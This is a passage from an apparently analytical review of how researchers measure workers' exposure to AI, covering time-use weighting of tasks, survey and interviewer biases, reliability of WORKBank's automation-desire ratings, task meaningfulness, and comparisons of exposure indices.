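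To check the method's ranking of tasks, the researchers recruited workers from five occupations and kept 10 or 11 from each after quality checks. The correlation between the method's ranking and the workers' combined ranking ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Individual workers agreed with their own group about as well, with average correlations of 0.46 to 0.67. These results are decent support for the order of the tasks, but nobody timed the work, and the researchers largely took O*NET's frequencies as correct. Those frequencies are themselves self-reports, so the method still depends on workers' memories.

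The new weights change some exposure scores a great deal:

| Occupation | Exposed share, O*NET core tasks counted double | Exposed share of estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 88% | 90% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |

A massage therapist's treatment plans and records are exposed, but the massages take most of the day. Many of an actuary's tasks, such as negotiating terms, are unexposed but take little time compared with the analysis. Under the new weights, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations drop off the list, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs. Their replacements include actuaries, economists and statisticians. An occupation that drops off can still be highly exposed. Bookkeeping clerks leave the list even though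 their score rises from 76% to 80%, because other occupations' scores rise more.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain the shift by saying that quick transactions, such as updating a record, take little time in total. But the shift may be partly a product of the method. A customer service representative who takes 60 six-minute calls a day spends six hours on them. Because the frequency scale stops at seven, each call would have to last 51 minutes to fill the same time, and the ranking is unlikely to allow that if calls are among the shortest tasks. The method may therefore undercount the short, constant tasks that fill many clerical jobs. Timing a few dozen clerks would help settle whether it does.

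One of their comparisons also suggests that how often workers do a task is a very poor proxy for the hours they spend on it. In most occupations, ranking tasks by frequency alone gives an order with no significant relation to the new time estimates. In the 131 of 876 occupations where the relation is significant, it is negative on average.

### Important work and time-consuming work

Many indices weight tasks by importance, which is different from time spent. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important, but presumably spend far longer cutting hair.

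In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked separately how important work activities were and how many hours they took. Their 410 respondents chose the five activities most important to their role from a list of 18, ranked them, and gave weekly hours for each. The questionnaire also covered the mental abilities each activity needs and took about 30 minutes in total.

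Problem solving and decision making ranked first and second in importance. Checking ranked third and took 10.2 hours a week. Computer use ranked fifth but took the most time, 15.7 hours. Using tools (14.7 hours) and managing people (13.4 hours) also took more time than their importance would suggest.

The activities overlap, since people often solve problems at a computer, so some respondents may have counted the same hour twice. The design also probably understates the gap. Respondents gave hours only for their five most important activities, so a dull activity could fill two days a week and go unrecorded if it wasn't among the five. An interviewer looking for work suitable for automation should ask which activities take the most time before asking which are most important.

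### Work between the named tasks

Even accurate hours for every listed task can miss part of the day. Some work is hidden inside a task, as when the payroll clerk's "Compute wages and deductions" is mostly phone calls to site managers. Other work falls between tasks, such as waiting for an approval or finding one's place after an interruption. Checking can be either, depending on whether the worker counts it as part of the task.

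For *Learning About Work Tasks to Inform Intelligent Assistant Design* (2019), Trippas, Spina and colleagues asked 401 workers with degrees to name four tasks of different lengths, from under half an hour to more than a day. The survey also included questions about interruptions and took a median of 16 minutes. Asking specifically for a short task should bring up work that people would otherwise think too small to mention. The coding lost some detail because each answer could go into only one category. For example, "Write an email to advance a project" was coded as communication, with no record of the project work.

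A walk-through of a real day can recover these pieces. Suppose that the coordinator's diary has "letters, 9 to 10". Going through the hour with an interviewer might produce this:

- 25 minutes writing letters
- 10 minutes answering a client's call from the records
- 10 minutes waiting for a vet to confirm a date
- 10 minutes checking names and addresses
- 5 minutes working out which letters were still to do

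If AI halves the writing time, it saves about 12 minutes, though someone with only the diary entry would expect it to save 30. The walk-through also shows that a quicker answer from the vet would save nearly as much time as the AI.

The picture-based interviews by Kelly and colleagues took 40 to 70 minutes each, including handing back the equipment, and rebuilding each day from the pictures and notes took about three more hours. For 1,500 people, the number in WORKBank's final sample, this would come to roughly 1,400 hours of interviews and 4,500 hours of coding. A study that covered only working hours would take less time. Interviewers can also do without the camera, but then they rely on workers' memory again. Cameras are hard to introduce in many workplaces, and some participants took theirs off to write confidential emails or because colleagues objected.

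A single day is also a small sample. If the payroll clerk does the monthly wages in one day, a walk-through of a randomly chosen working day will miss them about 20 times out of 21. Across many clerks the misses and hits average out, so one day from each is enough to describe the occupation. To describe one clerk's job, the interviewer needs several days or a separate question about monthly work.

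For a large survey, a sensible compromise would be to ask everyone to divide up last week's hours and to ask perhaps one participant in ten to also describe one day step by step. If the smaller group's weekly answers overstate letter-writing by a third compared with their accounts of the day, the researchers can correct the estimate for everyone else.

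## Does it matter who asks and who answers?

People who misreport their hours mostly do so by accident, but people asked whether AI could take over a task may also have something to gain or lose by their answer. If the payroll clerk's firm sends out a questionnaire about automation, the clerk will probably wonder what the firm plans to do with the results.

### Reasons to shade an answer

A clerk who expects job cuts has a reason to say that AI couldn't do the work. Such answers would lower ratings of automation potential and raise ratings of how much human involvement a task needs. Other worried workers might overstate what AI can do in order to seem adaptable. About 6% of participants voiced a fear that AI would replace them in the spoken answers that Shao and colleagues collected for WORKBank. Some participants therefore clearly had a motive to shade their ratings, but the figure doesn't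 show that they did so, and those who wanted to hide the motive were unlikely to mention it in a recorded answer.

Long before chatbots, psychologists met the same problem in job analysis, the systematic description of jobs that employers use for hiring, training and setting pay. Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, suggest that distortion may be greatest when the results affect something the respondent values, such as pay. Workers surely value keeping their jobs too, so their accounts of what AI could automate may be distorted in the same way.

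Pride in their skill, like fear, can lead workers to say that a task is difficult and needs a person. Morgeson and Campion think that people are much more likely to distort ratings of the abilities a job requires than reports of concrete tasks. Few people would misreport whether they change a jet engine's fan blades once a week. If they are right, workers' task lists are more reliable than their automation ratings, because whether AI could do a task depends on the abilities it requires.

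Stigma should lead people to under-report their use of AI, and perhaps also how useful they find it. In interviews that Anthropic (2025) ran with its own AI interviewer, 69% of the general workforce sample mentioned social stigma around using AI at work. One fact-checker didn't tell colleagues about using AI but told the interviewer. Stigma may therefore distort what people tell a manager more than what they tell an outside researcher.

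Workers who want to please an interviewer can shift their answers toward what that person seems to want. They might sound keen on AI to a researcher who builds it and wary of it to a union representative. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewing, cites an experiment by Rhim and colleagues in which more conversational chatbots got people to reveal more about themselves but also slightly increased social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

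Not knowing what current AI can do can bias workers' answers as much as a motive can. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave up will probably rate AI too low, while someone who knows it only from advertisements may rate it too high. Shao and colleagues also collected experts' ratings, partly because workers may have had little exposure to what AI can now do. Workers who rate an AI system they have never used are guessing, much like the new job holders Morgeson and Campion describe, who often have to guess about tasks they have never performed.

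The evidence that these influences exist is better than the evidence of how much they change ratings. Morgeson and Campion say they don't aim to prove that the errors occur or to estimate their size. An experiment could fairly easily do both for the fear of job cuts. Researchers could randomly split participants into two equal groups, show one group's answers only to a university, and give the employer a summary of the other's. If participants knew beforehand who would see their answers, the difference in average ratings would show how much the employer's involvement matters.

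### How reliable are people's ratings of their own jobs?

Morgeson and Campion list 16 possible sources of error. Six are social, such as conformity and impression management, and ten are cognitive, such as carelessness and the halo effect, where a general impression influences every separate rating.

Reliability is easier to measure than accuracy because it only requires comparing ratings with each other. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) pooled 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Job holders gave less reliable ratings than professional job analysts or technical experts such as supervisors. After correcting for the number of raters and the length of the questionnaire, ratings of specific tasks were more reliable than ratings of general activities. Scales of frequency and importance were the most reliable. The older studies it cites found reliabilities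 from the 0.50s to the 0.70s for frequency and duration, but only from the 0.30s to the 0.50s for difficulty. Judging whether AI could do a task is probably more like judging its difficulty than its frequency or duration.

Some of the disagreement among job holders reflects real differences in their work. The clinic's two coordinators have the same title but spend their weeks very differently, so their answers should differ. Two analysts reading the same job description don't have that reason to disagree. Morgeson and Campion call differences within a job an intractable problem for anyone trying to identify errors, and note that surveys of time spent on tasks tend to show the largest differences.

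Averaging over more people reduces random error. Dierdorff and Wilson used the Spearman-Brown formula to put studies with different numbers of raters on an equal footing. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.30, averaging three raters gives a reliability of 0.56, averaging ten gives 0.81, and averaging 25 gives 0.91. A WORKBank average based on only a few people's ratings could therefore be quite noisy.

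Averaging ratings doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If fear leads every payroll clerk to rate AI one point too low, the average of a thousand clerks is still one point too low. Morgeson and Campion warn that pressure to conform can even make people agree more. A high reliability figure therefore doesn't show that the answers are honest.

### Who is missing from the panel?

Prolific and Upwork recruit people who are willing to find and do paid work online. This probably favours people who are comfortable with technology, and it misses many people in manual and low-paid jobs who have little reason to use a computer. Anthropic also recruited through crowdworker platforms, and acknowledges that its participants may therefore have been more positive or more experienced than the general workforce. In its general sample, 16% had computer or mathematical jobs and 14% worked in arts, design,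 entertainment or media.

WORKBank's sample roughly matches the US workforce by sector, but accountants on Prolific may still think about AI differently from other accountants. Weighting, the usual remedy for an unbalanced sample, gives more influence to answers from underrepresented groups.

In an invented workforce, half the workers do office jobs and half do manual jobs. A survey panel has 80 office workers, of whom 60% want AI to do more of their tasks, and 20 manual workers, of whom 30% do. The unweighted average is 54%. To match the workforce, each office worker's answer gets a weight of 50/80, or 0.625, and each manual worker's answer gets a weight of 50/20, or 2.5. The weighted average is 45%.

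This comes at some cost in precision. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64

So the 100 answers are about as informative as 64 from a balanced random sample. This is usually a price worth paying.

The more serious problem is that the 20 manual workers on the panel may not be typical. If they like computers more than their colleagues do, the true figure for manual workers might be 15%, which would make the correct overall figure 37.5%, but weighting by occupation would still give 45%. Researchers can also weight by how often people use AI if a better survey has measured this for the whole workforce. Even then, they have to assume that panel members hold similar views to other people with the same job and AI use.

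Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing from a survey altogether. WORKBank covers only computer-based tasks, so its answers, however weighted, can't show what warehouse workers think about automating warehouse work.

### Forms, voices and follow-up questions

Written forms are cheap and put the same words to everyone, but researchers can't use them to ask what someone meant. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,243 US adults gave their views on immigration and tariffs. Some talked to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. They wrote more than twice as many words as people who took a standard survey, and gave 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. They took a median of about 14 minutes, compared with 6 for the standard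 survey.

People say even more when they speak than when they type. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system interview people in Germany about migration. Those who spoke produced an average of 609 words, compared with 300 for those who typed, and typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. That difference could matter a lot for a step-by-step account of a working day.

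Voice interviews lose more people than chat interviews. Of those using voice, 56% reported no difficulty answering, compared with 79% of those typing, and most people who could choose picked chat. Of the 1,039 people assigned to a format, 571 were included in the analysis. About a quarter of the original group were excluded because the researchers couldn't link their records, and many others didn't finish, especially if they had to use voice. The interviewer's good ratings come only from the people who stayed. In WORKBank, workers record their answers without follow-up questions, which avoids the timing problems of a spoken conversation but leaves vague answers unclarified.

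AI can conduct long interviews. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer conducted a 30-minute, 123-question telephone survey. However, respondents who got a shorter version were more likely to feel at least as comfortable with AI as with a human interviewer.

Whether people are more candid with a machine depends on what they are reluctant to disclose. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, years of research suggest that people may reveal more about sensitive subjects in automated surveys than to a human interviewer, and that some reveal more by voice than on a web form. An automated interview could help with stigma, since an employee who secretly uses AI wouldn't have to face an interviewer's reaction. It would do much less to ease fear of job cuts, which depends on who reads the transcript afterwards.

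### How good are AI interviewers?

Chopra and Haaland (2025), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, were among the first economists to test the method. In 395 early interviews about investing in the stock market, most respondents preferred the AI to a human interviewer. They also found that the interviews predicted economic behaviour six months later. This is stronger evidence than respondents' satisfaction, because it shows that their answers had some connection with what they later did.

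Preferences for a human or AI interviewer vary between studies. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 60 of the 66 people who completed an interview felt comfortable. Still, 38% leaned towards a human interviewer and 20% towards an AI, while the rest were in the middle. The preference question was ambiguous, so the exact split is not very informative.

In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) asked eight sociology PhD students to grade interviews on subjects such as career choice and trust in government. The graders didn't know which transcripts came from an AI. They compared each interview with what a human expert could have achieved by text chat and face to face. A grade of 3 meant the interview matched an average expert's, and a 5 meant it matched the best expert's.

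| Interview | Grade against an expert using text chat | Grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so the gap between AI voice and face-to-face interviews could easily be chance in either column. The human interviewers were PhD students or recent graduates, so the test doesn't compare AI with veteran interviewers. In the table, typing does seem to handicap both humans and AI.

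*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) held the format constant by randomly assigning 41 university students to a text interview about seeking academic help, led either by a trained non-expert or by a small language model running on the researchers' own server. The median interview time was about the same for both, at 28 to 29 minutes. The AI took 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39, so the AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the humans. Students wrote 65% more in total for the AI, although their individual answers tended to be shorter.

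Coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. Answers to the AI interviewer averaged 3.6, and answers to the human interviewers averaged 3.8. The study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students with the AI interviewer skipped questions, 22 times in all, while nobody skipped a question from a human. They may have felt less obliged to answer a machine, or grown tired of its follow-ups.

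Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*. In a study with 399 participants, they compared two chatbots based on language models with one that asked fixed questions. According to Geiecke and Jaravel's summary, language models made the experience more satisfying but didn't make the answers richer. Longer transcripts therefore may not contain more information about the job.

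In the largest test, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an AI voice interviewer, a human recruiter or a choice between them. Given the choice, 78% picked the AI. AI-led interviews were slightly more likely to cover enough of the required topics (42% against 39%). Applicants found them less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination (3.3%, against 6.0% of those who spoke to a human). Unlike survey volunteers, these applicants had a strong reason to finish the interview, because they wanted a job.

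Most of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may well interview better, though this isn't guaranteed. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their GPT-4o instructions with the newly released GPT-5, it asked too many follow-up questions and let the conversation wander, so they went back to the older model. Anyone who repeats a survey each year to track opinion will have to keep the same interviewer or test how much a new one changes the answers.

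### When an AI asks about AI

People who dislike AI are presumably more likely to refuse an AI interviewer. In the hiring experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Suppose 40 of 100 workers oppose automation of their tasks and five of them refuse to take part. The interviewer would find 35 opponents among the remaining 95 people, or 37% instead of 40%. That error is small, but refusals could be much more common when no job depends on the interview.

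Anthropic acknowledges that its participants knew an AI was asking about their AI use, and that this could have changed their answers. Politeness would push them towards praise, and suspicion of the company towards criticism or silence. The chatbots in the study by Cuevas and colleagues also asked about AI, specifically alignment, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But all three groups talked to a chatbot, so comparing them can't show how having a machine ask the questions affected the answers.

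An AI company's involvement can also shape the questions. Anthropic put its hypotheses about each group into the interviewer's instructions, which could have steered the follow-up questions towards confirming them. The stated goal for the general workforce was to understand how people integrate AI tools into their work, which assumes that they do. Human researchers reviewed the interview plan. Anthropic also published the transcripts, so outsiders can check for leading questions, although they can't tell whether the same people would have answered someone else differently.

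Social Science Space (2026) includes a broader objection from qualitative researchers, that an AI interviewer follows instructions but misses what goes unspoken in a conversation. This is plainly a risk in a text interview. If the payroll clerk hesitates for ten seconds before typing that AI could never do the job, a transcript without timings looks the same as one from a clerk who is certain.

The conversation may even change the opinion it is meant to record. In the experiment reported by IDEA at The Ohio State University, people's views became very slightly more polarised after they had explained them to the chatbot, by 0.064 for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs. Still, a study that has an AI discuss automation with workers before they rate their tasks should ask a randomly chosen group of them for the ratings first.

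A direct test of the sponsor's effect would randomly vary whether a human or an AI asks the questions and whether the study comes from a university or an AI company. Suppose that ratings of automation desire have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the five-point scale. Researchers would then need about 720 people, roughly half of WORKBank's final sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference between the two sponsors. They would need about 2,900 to have the same chance of detecting a quarter-point difference in the sponsor's effect between human and AI interviewers.

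## Which tasks do workers want to hand to AI?

Workers in WORKBank rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to do particular tasks. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks, 4 or higher for only 7.1%, and 2 or lower for only 6.2%. Shao and colleagues call an average above 3 a positive attitude, but a 3 means "moderately", which isn't neutral. If every average above 2, or "slightly", counted as positive, the share would be about 94%.

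### Reasons for handing a task over

Participants who chose 3 or more could tick several reasons. In 69.4% of these responses, they said automation would free up time for higher-value work. In fewer than half (46.6%), they called the task repetitive or tedious. They expected better quality in the same share, and called the task stressful or draining in 25.5%. The most common reason is also the vaguest, because it depends on how workers would use the time saved, and an employer may want it used differently.

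Workers wanted less automation for tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.28) and for tasks where they feared losing their job to AI (−0.22). Both relationships are weak. A task's rank for enjoyment accounts for about 8% of the variation in its rank for desired automation, and its rank for fear of job loss accounts for about 5%. Workers must therefore want to hand over many tasks they enjoy and keep many they dislike.

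Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where the average rating was above 3 for only 17.1% of tasks. People in these jobs still saw some uses for AI. One graphic designer used it for research and thought it could be a "game-changer" for efficiency and even creativity, but said "I create my design by myself." An art director would let AI summarise tasks and tighten up writing but not brainstorm, partly because it does that badly. A better model might remove the art director's objection about quality, but probably not the designer's objection.

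These are some of the tasks from the two ends of the list:

| Task | Occupation | Average desire |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule appointments with clients | Tax preparers | 5.00 |
| Maintain files relating to emergency calls | Public safety telecommunicators | 4.67 |
| Issue and record adjustments to pay | Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 4.60 |
| Apply analytic methods to logistics operations | Logistics analysts | 4.33 |
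| Create designs, concepts and sample layouts | Graphic designers | 1.78 |
| Prepare, examine or analyse accounting records | Accountants and auditors | 1.75 |
| Code, classify and catalogue library materials | Librarians | 1.67 |
| Write stories, articles, editorials or newsletters | Editors | 1.60 |
| Contact vendors to ask whether materials are available | Logistics analysts | 1.50 |
| Trace lost, delayed or misdirected baggage | Ticket agents and travel clerks | 1.50 |

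At least half of the 20 tasks workers most want to hand to AI involve keeping records, files or backups. The 20 they least want to hand over include writing and design, but also cataloguing books and keying information into a computer to create layouts, which sound much like the clerical work in the top 20. Logistics analysts, who have tasks in both groups, would hand over the analysis and keep the calls to vendors, although an outsider might have guessed the reverse.

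### How firm is the ranking?

Two editors in WORKBank differed on whether they wanted to use AI. One, with three to five years of experience, was "resistant" to using it and, if forced to use it, would check every suggested correction carefully. The other, with more than ten years of experience, already used AI for emails and wanted to use it more for proofreading and editing.

This kind of disagreement is normal in the data. Shao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for workers' demographics, experience, AI use and attitudes to AI. They then split the remaining variation in desire for automation into variance between tasks (0.066) and residual variance, which covers differences between ratings of the same task (1.254). Differences between tasks therefore account for about 5% of the remaining variation (0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254)).

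Averaging helps, but WORKBank has few ratings to average. Even if all 7,016 ratings concerned the final 844 tasks, that would be about eight per task. The standard error of an average of eight ratings is:

√(1.254 / 8) ≈ 0.40

The standard deviation between tasks is √0.066, or about 0.26. So the typical error in a task's average is larger than the typical difference between tasks. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of eight ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.30. A reliability of 0.80 would require 76 ratings per task, or about 16,000 participants at about four ratings per person.

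The extreme averages are the least trustworthy, because a task can easily end up at the top or bottom of a long list by chance. If three telecommunicators produced the 4.67 in the table and the average over all tasks is about 3, then given the variances above, the best estimate of a much larger group's average is only about 3.2.

The 46.1% figure shows that workers' desire for automation is moderate overall. Because the task averages are noisy, it doesn't show that workers clearly want AI for 46% of tasks and don't want it for the rest. If every task had the same true average, just under 3, random error would still push nearly half of the observed averages above 3.

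The 5% figure may be somewhat too low. People in different occupations differ in income and education, so controlling for these can remove some real differences between tasks. The model also has no term for individual workers, so a worker's habit of rating everything high or low counts as disagreement about the task. Asking each worker to rank a dozen of their own tasks would largely avoid that problem and would probably be more useful to someone deciding what to automate first.

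Shao and colleagues reply that the task-level signal is small to moderate but real, and they repeat the analysis with 238 "high-signal" tasks. In this subset, the task explains 40.5% of the remaining variation. They also group tasks into four categories by workers' desire for automation and experts' ratings of AI's capability, and no category's share of tasks changes by more than 2.6 percentage points.

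However, they chose these tasks because workers agreed about them and because their averages were far from the overall mean. These two filters would raise the figure even if everyone had answered at random. A rough calculation using random ratings as spread out as WORKBank's gives about 20% for tasks with eight ratings each and nearly 50% for tasks with four. The stable shares are not much more reassuring, because if a coin toss had decided which tasks scored high on desire, about half would do so in both the full list and the subset.

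Patterns across many tasks are more believable than any single task's rank. Record-keeping ranks near the top in jobs as different as petroleum engineering and data entry, so the pattern doesn't depend on a handful of like-minded people. The evidence from the bottom of the list is a bit weaker. Nine of the bottom 20 tasks belong to editors, graphic designers, and producers and directors, but a few designers who dislike AI could have lowered several of the averages. The 17.1% for the whole sector is better evidence because it draws on more people.

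Ratings can depend about as much on who answers as on which task they rate. Workers with more than ten years of experience rated their desire for automation 0.23 points higher than those with one or two years, a gap nearly as large as the standard deviation between tasks.

### When one person's busywork is another's real work

Workers may disagree so much about the same task because some answer carelessly, but also because they experience the task differently. Ghia and colleagues measured one such difference, how pointless the task feels. They adapted five statements from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as "I perform this task only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances." Workers who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the responses into a single score.

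When this score was one standard deviation higher, desire for automation was 0.39 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48), and workers rated the involvement AI would need from them 0.22 points lower. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents were among the most pointless tasks, while fundraising events and lesson planning were among the least.

Ghia and colleagues describe a model with a separate term for each task, so the 0.39 mainly reflects differences between people who rated the same task, although the paper presents it as a finding about tasks. A loan officer who sees applications as empty procedure will probably be keener to hand them over than one who sees them as a way to help families buy homes. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement in WORKBank is meaningful. However, each person gave both ratings in one sitting, so someone who was fed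 up with work that day might have called a task pointless and wanted to hand it over for the same reason.

Workers' sense that a task is pointless is also a poor guide to whether their organisation needs it. One nurse in the survey found recording patients' vital signs less meaningful than ordering and interpreting tests, but the next nurse on the ward still needs the record. Ghia and colleagues make a similar point about compliance work and conclude that such tasks may suit AI if it can do them reliably.

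*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* analyses different questions from the same survey, so the two papers can't confirm each other's results. Both report 202 workers, 171 tasks and 22 occupations, with the same average age and share of women, and they have two authors in common.

### Does AI reach the enjoyable tasks first?

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* compares how meaningful workers find tasks with how exposed those tasks are to AI. It measures exposure using patents for AI inventions and counts a task as exposed if it scores in the top quarter. Workers rated 33 statements about each task, including whether it makes them happy, needs new ideas, or helps them build relationships.

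The main results don't come directly from the workers. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o answer as a worker would, for 10,131 tasks, and then compared exposed and unexposed tasks in computer-based work. These were the differences that passed their tests, in points on a five-point scale:

| Quality of the task | Exposed tasks compared with unexposed tasks |
|---|---|
| Needs new ideas or creativity | +0.29 |
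| Makes the worker feel happy and positive | +0.13 |
| Leaves freedom in how to do it | +0.11 |
| Makes the worker feel socially supported | −0.11 |
| Builds relationships | −0.15 |
| Needs emotional awareness | −0.21 |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 |

The differences are rather small to support the researchers' warning of "mass demoralization" if AI takes over the creative and enjoyable parts of work. An extra 0.13 points of happiness is far too little to predict whether a particular exposed task is pleasant.

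GPT-4o's ratings differed from the workers' by an average of 1.1 points, about as much as workers differed from each other. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings than people did, and a consistent bias doesn't cancel out. On a scale from 0 to 4, it rated staff orientation sessions 3.5 for how much they help a human resources specialist flourish, while the workers rated them 1.7. If GPT-4o especially overrates the kinds of task that attract AI patents, that bias could produce the whole happiness gap.

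The workers' ratings point in the same direction for six of the seven qualities. The exception is creativity, which has the largest gap in the simulated data. The researchers suggest that workers underestimated how novel their tasks were, but the model seems more likely to have been wrong, since it read only a one-line description and the workers do the tasks. The human comparison is also limited because the researchers favoured exposed tasks when choosing the 171 tasks, which leaves less contrast to detect.

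The researchers also surveyed 197 AI developers about the same tasks. The developers rated how an AI system should behave when helping with the tasks but not how meaningful the tasks were, so the survey can't show whether developers misjudge which parts of a job people value. In the simulated ratings, the biggest disagreement was that workers wanted AI to be straightforward while developers wanted it to be polite, even if that made it somewhat less honest. In the human ratings, the average gap on that trait was 1.21 points. But the gap was 0.82 points even for the trait on which the two groups agreed most, so a good part of the 1.21 may be ordinary disagreement between individuals.

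### Is exposed work dull work?

Automation is often promised as relief from dull, dirty and dangerous work. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) examined how AI exposure relates to such conditions in 754 US occupations. Yu measured the conditions with an index of 21 O\*NET ratings, covering hazards, outdoor and unpleasant environments, repetition, and how much say people have over their work. Yu compared this index with two exposure measures, beta from the 2023 rubric and AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), a 2021 index based on the abilities an occupation needs.

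Occupations that were more exposed on either measure had better conditions. With every occupation weighted equally, an occupation one standard deviation higher on beta scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on the index than others in the same broad occupational group. For AIOE, the figure was 0.53.

Much of this is because language models mainly affect desk jobs. After Yu accounted for physical demands, wages, and the education and experience a job requires, the figure for beta shrank to 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The figure for AIOE shrank to 0.19, and its interval still excludes zero.

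The "dull" part of the index mixes two conditions. One is repetition, which includes repetitive movements, repeated tasks and working at a machine's pace. The other is a lack of discretion, meaning little authority to decide tasks and priorities. These are the separate results for beta, without the adjustments for physical demands, preparation and wages:

| Condition | Occupations weighted equally (95% interval) | Occupations weighted by employment (95% interval) |
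|---|---|---|
| Repetition and machine pacing | −0.102 (−0.233 to 0.028) | −0.121 (−0.242 to 0.001) |
| Lack of discretion | −0.334 (−0.452 to −0.216) | −0.458 (−0.759 to −0.156) |

People in exposed occupations clearly tend to have more say over their work. Their work is also less repetitive on AIOE, but on this measure that is uncertain. Yu didn't test whether the results for the two conditions differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a low "dull" score for exposed jobs isn't proof that they contain little repetition.

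Language models can do little of the work in some of the dullest jobs, such as cleaning hotel rooms. Housekeeping cleaners score 1.18 standard deviations above average on the dull part of the index and belong to a group of 286 occupations with relatively poor conditions and low exposure on both measures. That group has 41 million jobs, almost a third of the employment in Yu's sample. Robots or better staffing might help these workers.

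This is consistent with the workers in WORKBank wanting to hand over repetitive tasks, because Yu compares whole occupations, while they compared tasks within their own. A petroleum engineer may have a varied job with plenty of freedom and still want to stop updating drilling records. O\*NET's occupational averages can't show that, and they don't measure boredom or what workers want to change.

### How much accuracy is enjoyment worth?

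WORKBank asks people to suppose that AI can do the task completely, so they don't have to choose between keeping an enjoyable task and getting a better result. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) forced that choice by asking 200 people to act as managers and assign each of a series of projects to either a worker or an AI system. Participants saw how accurate the worker and the AI would probably be on each project, and how much the worker would enjoy it compared with the alternative task.

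The researchers modelled the probability of choosing the worker as:

P(worker) = σ(a + b × accuracy difference + c × enjoyment)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, a is a general leaning towards the worker or the AI, and the accuracy difference is the worker's accuracy minus the AI's. The ratio b/c, which came to about 3.5, is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the worker's enjoyment had to be about 35 points higher to balance that, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

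Participants gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to granting a pleasant one. Offsetting one point of accuracy took 3.0 points of dislike, compared with 4.1 points of enjoyment. Collins and colleagues then told another 600 people how much was at stake in each project. For this group, offsetting a point of accuracy took 3.0 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high, so enjoyment counted for less as mistakes became more serious.

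These numbers don't measure what a real firm would pay. Participants read the worker's enjoyment off a screen, and nobody lost money or had to face an unhappy colleague. They were also deciding about someone else's work. Workers choosing for themselves might give their own enjoyment much more weight, or less if they feared being blamed for mistakes.

But someone other than the worker often makes this decision, and in future a language model might make it. Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 models. When the stakes were low, most models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. When the stakes were high, 11 of the 21 gave it so little weight that, according to the fitted formula, no amount of enjoyment would have outweighed a five-point accuracy gap, the smallest in the experiment.

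## How much do exposure measures agree with one another?

Researchers can check workers' answers about what AI could do against an exposure index, but the result depends on which index they use. The 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues put paralegals at 0.53, while a newer index by Mouchel and colleagues puts them at 0.86, so a paralegal's answers can't agree with both.

### How the main indices are built

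Frey and Osborne built their 2013 index from AI researchers' votes on whether each of 70 whole occupations could be automated. They used a statistical model based on nine O\*NET ratings to extend those votes to all other occupations. Epoch AI groups the ratings into perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, all areas where machines seemed weak at the time. Occupations that scored above 70% counted as high-risk. Any mistake in the votes would also affect the scores of other occupations with similar ratings.

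Felten and co-authors based the AIOE index, which Yu used, on the abilities that occupations require. Crowdworkers judged how closely AI applications relate to the abilities in O\*NET, and an occupation scores high if it relies on abilities with strong links to AI. Many desk jobs need the same abilities, such as understanding written text, so they tend to get similar scores.

Michael Webb built his indices by extracting pairs of verbs and nouns from patents and measuring how much they overlap with O\*NET's task descriptions, using separate sets of patents for AI, software and industrial robots. This avoids asking anyone for an opinion, but a patent doesn't show that an invention works well or that anyone would pay for it.

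Other indices, including the one by Eloundou and colleagues, have people or language models rate tasks one at a time against a written rubric.

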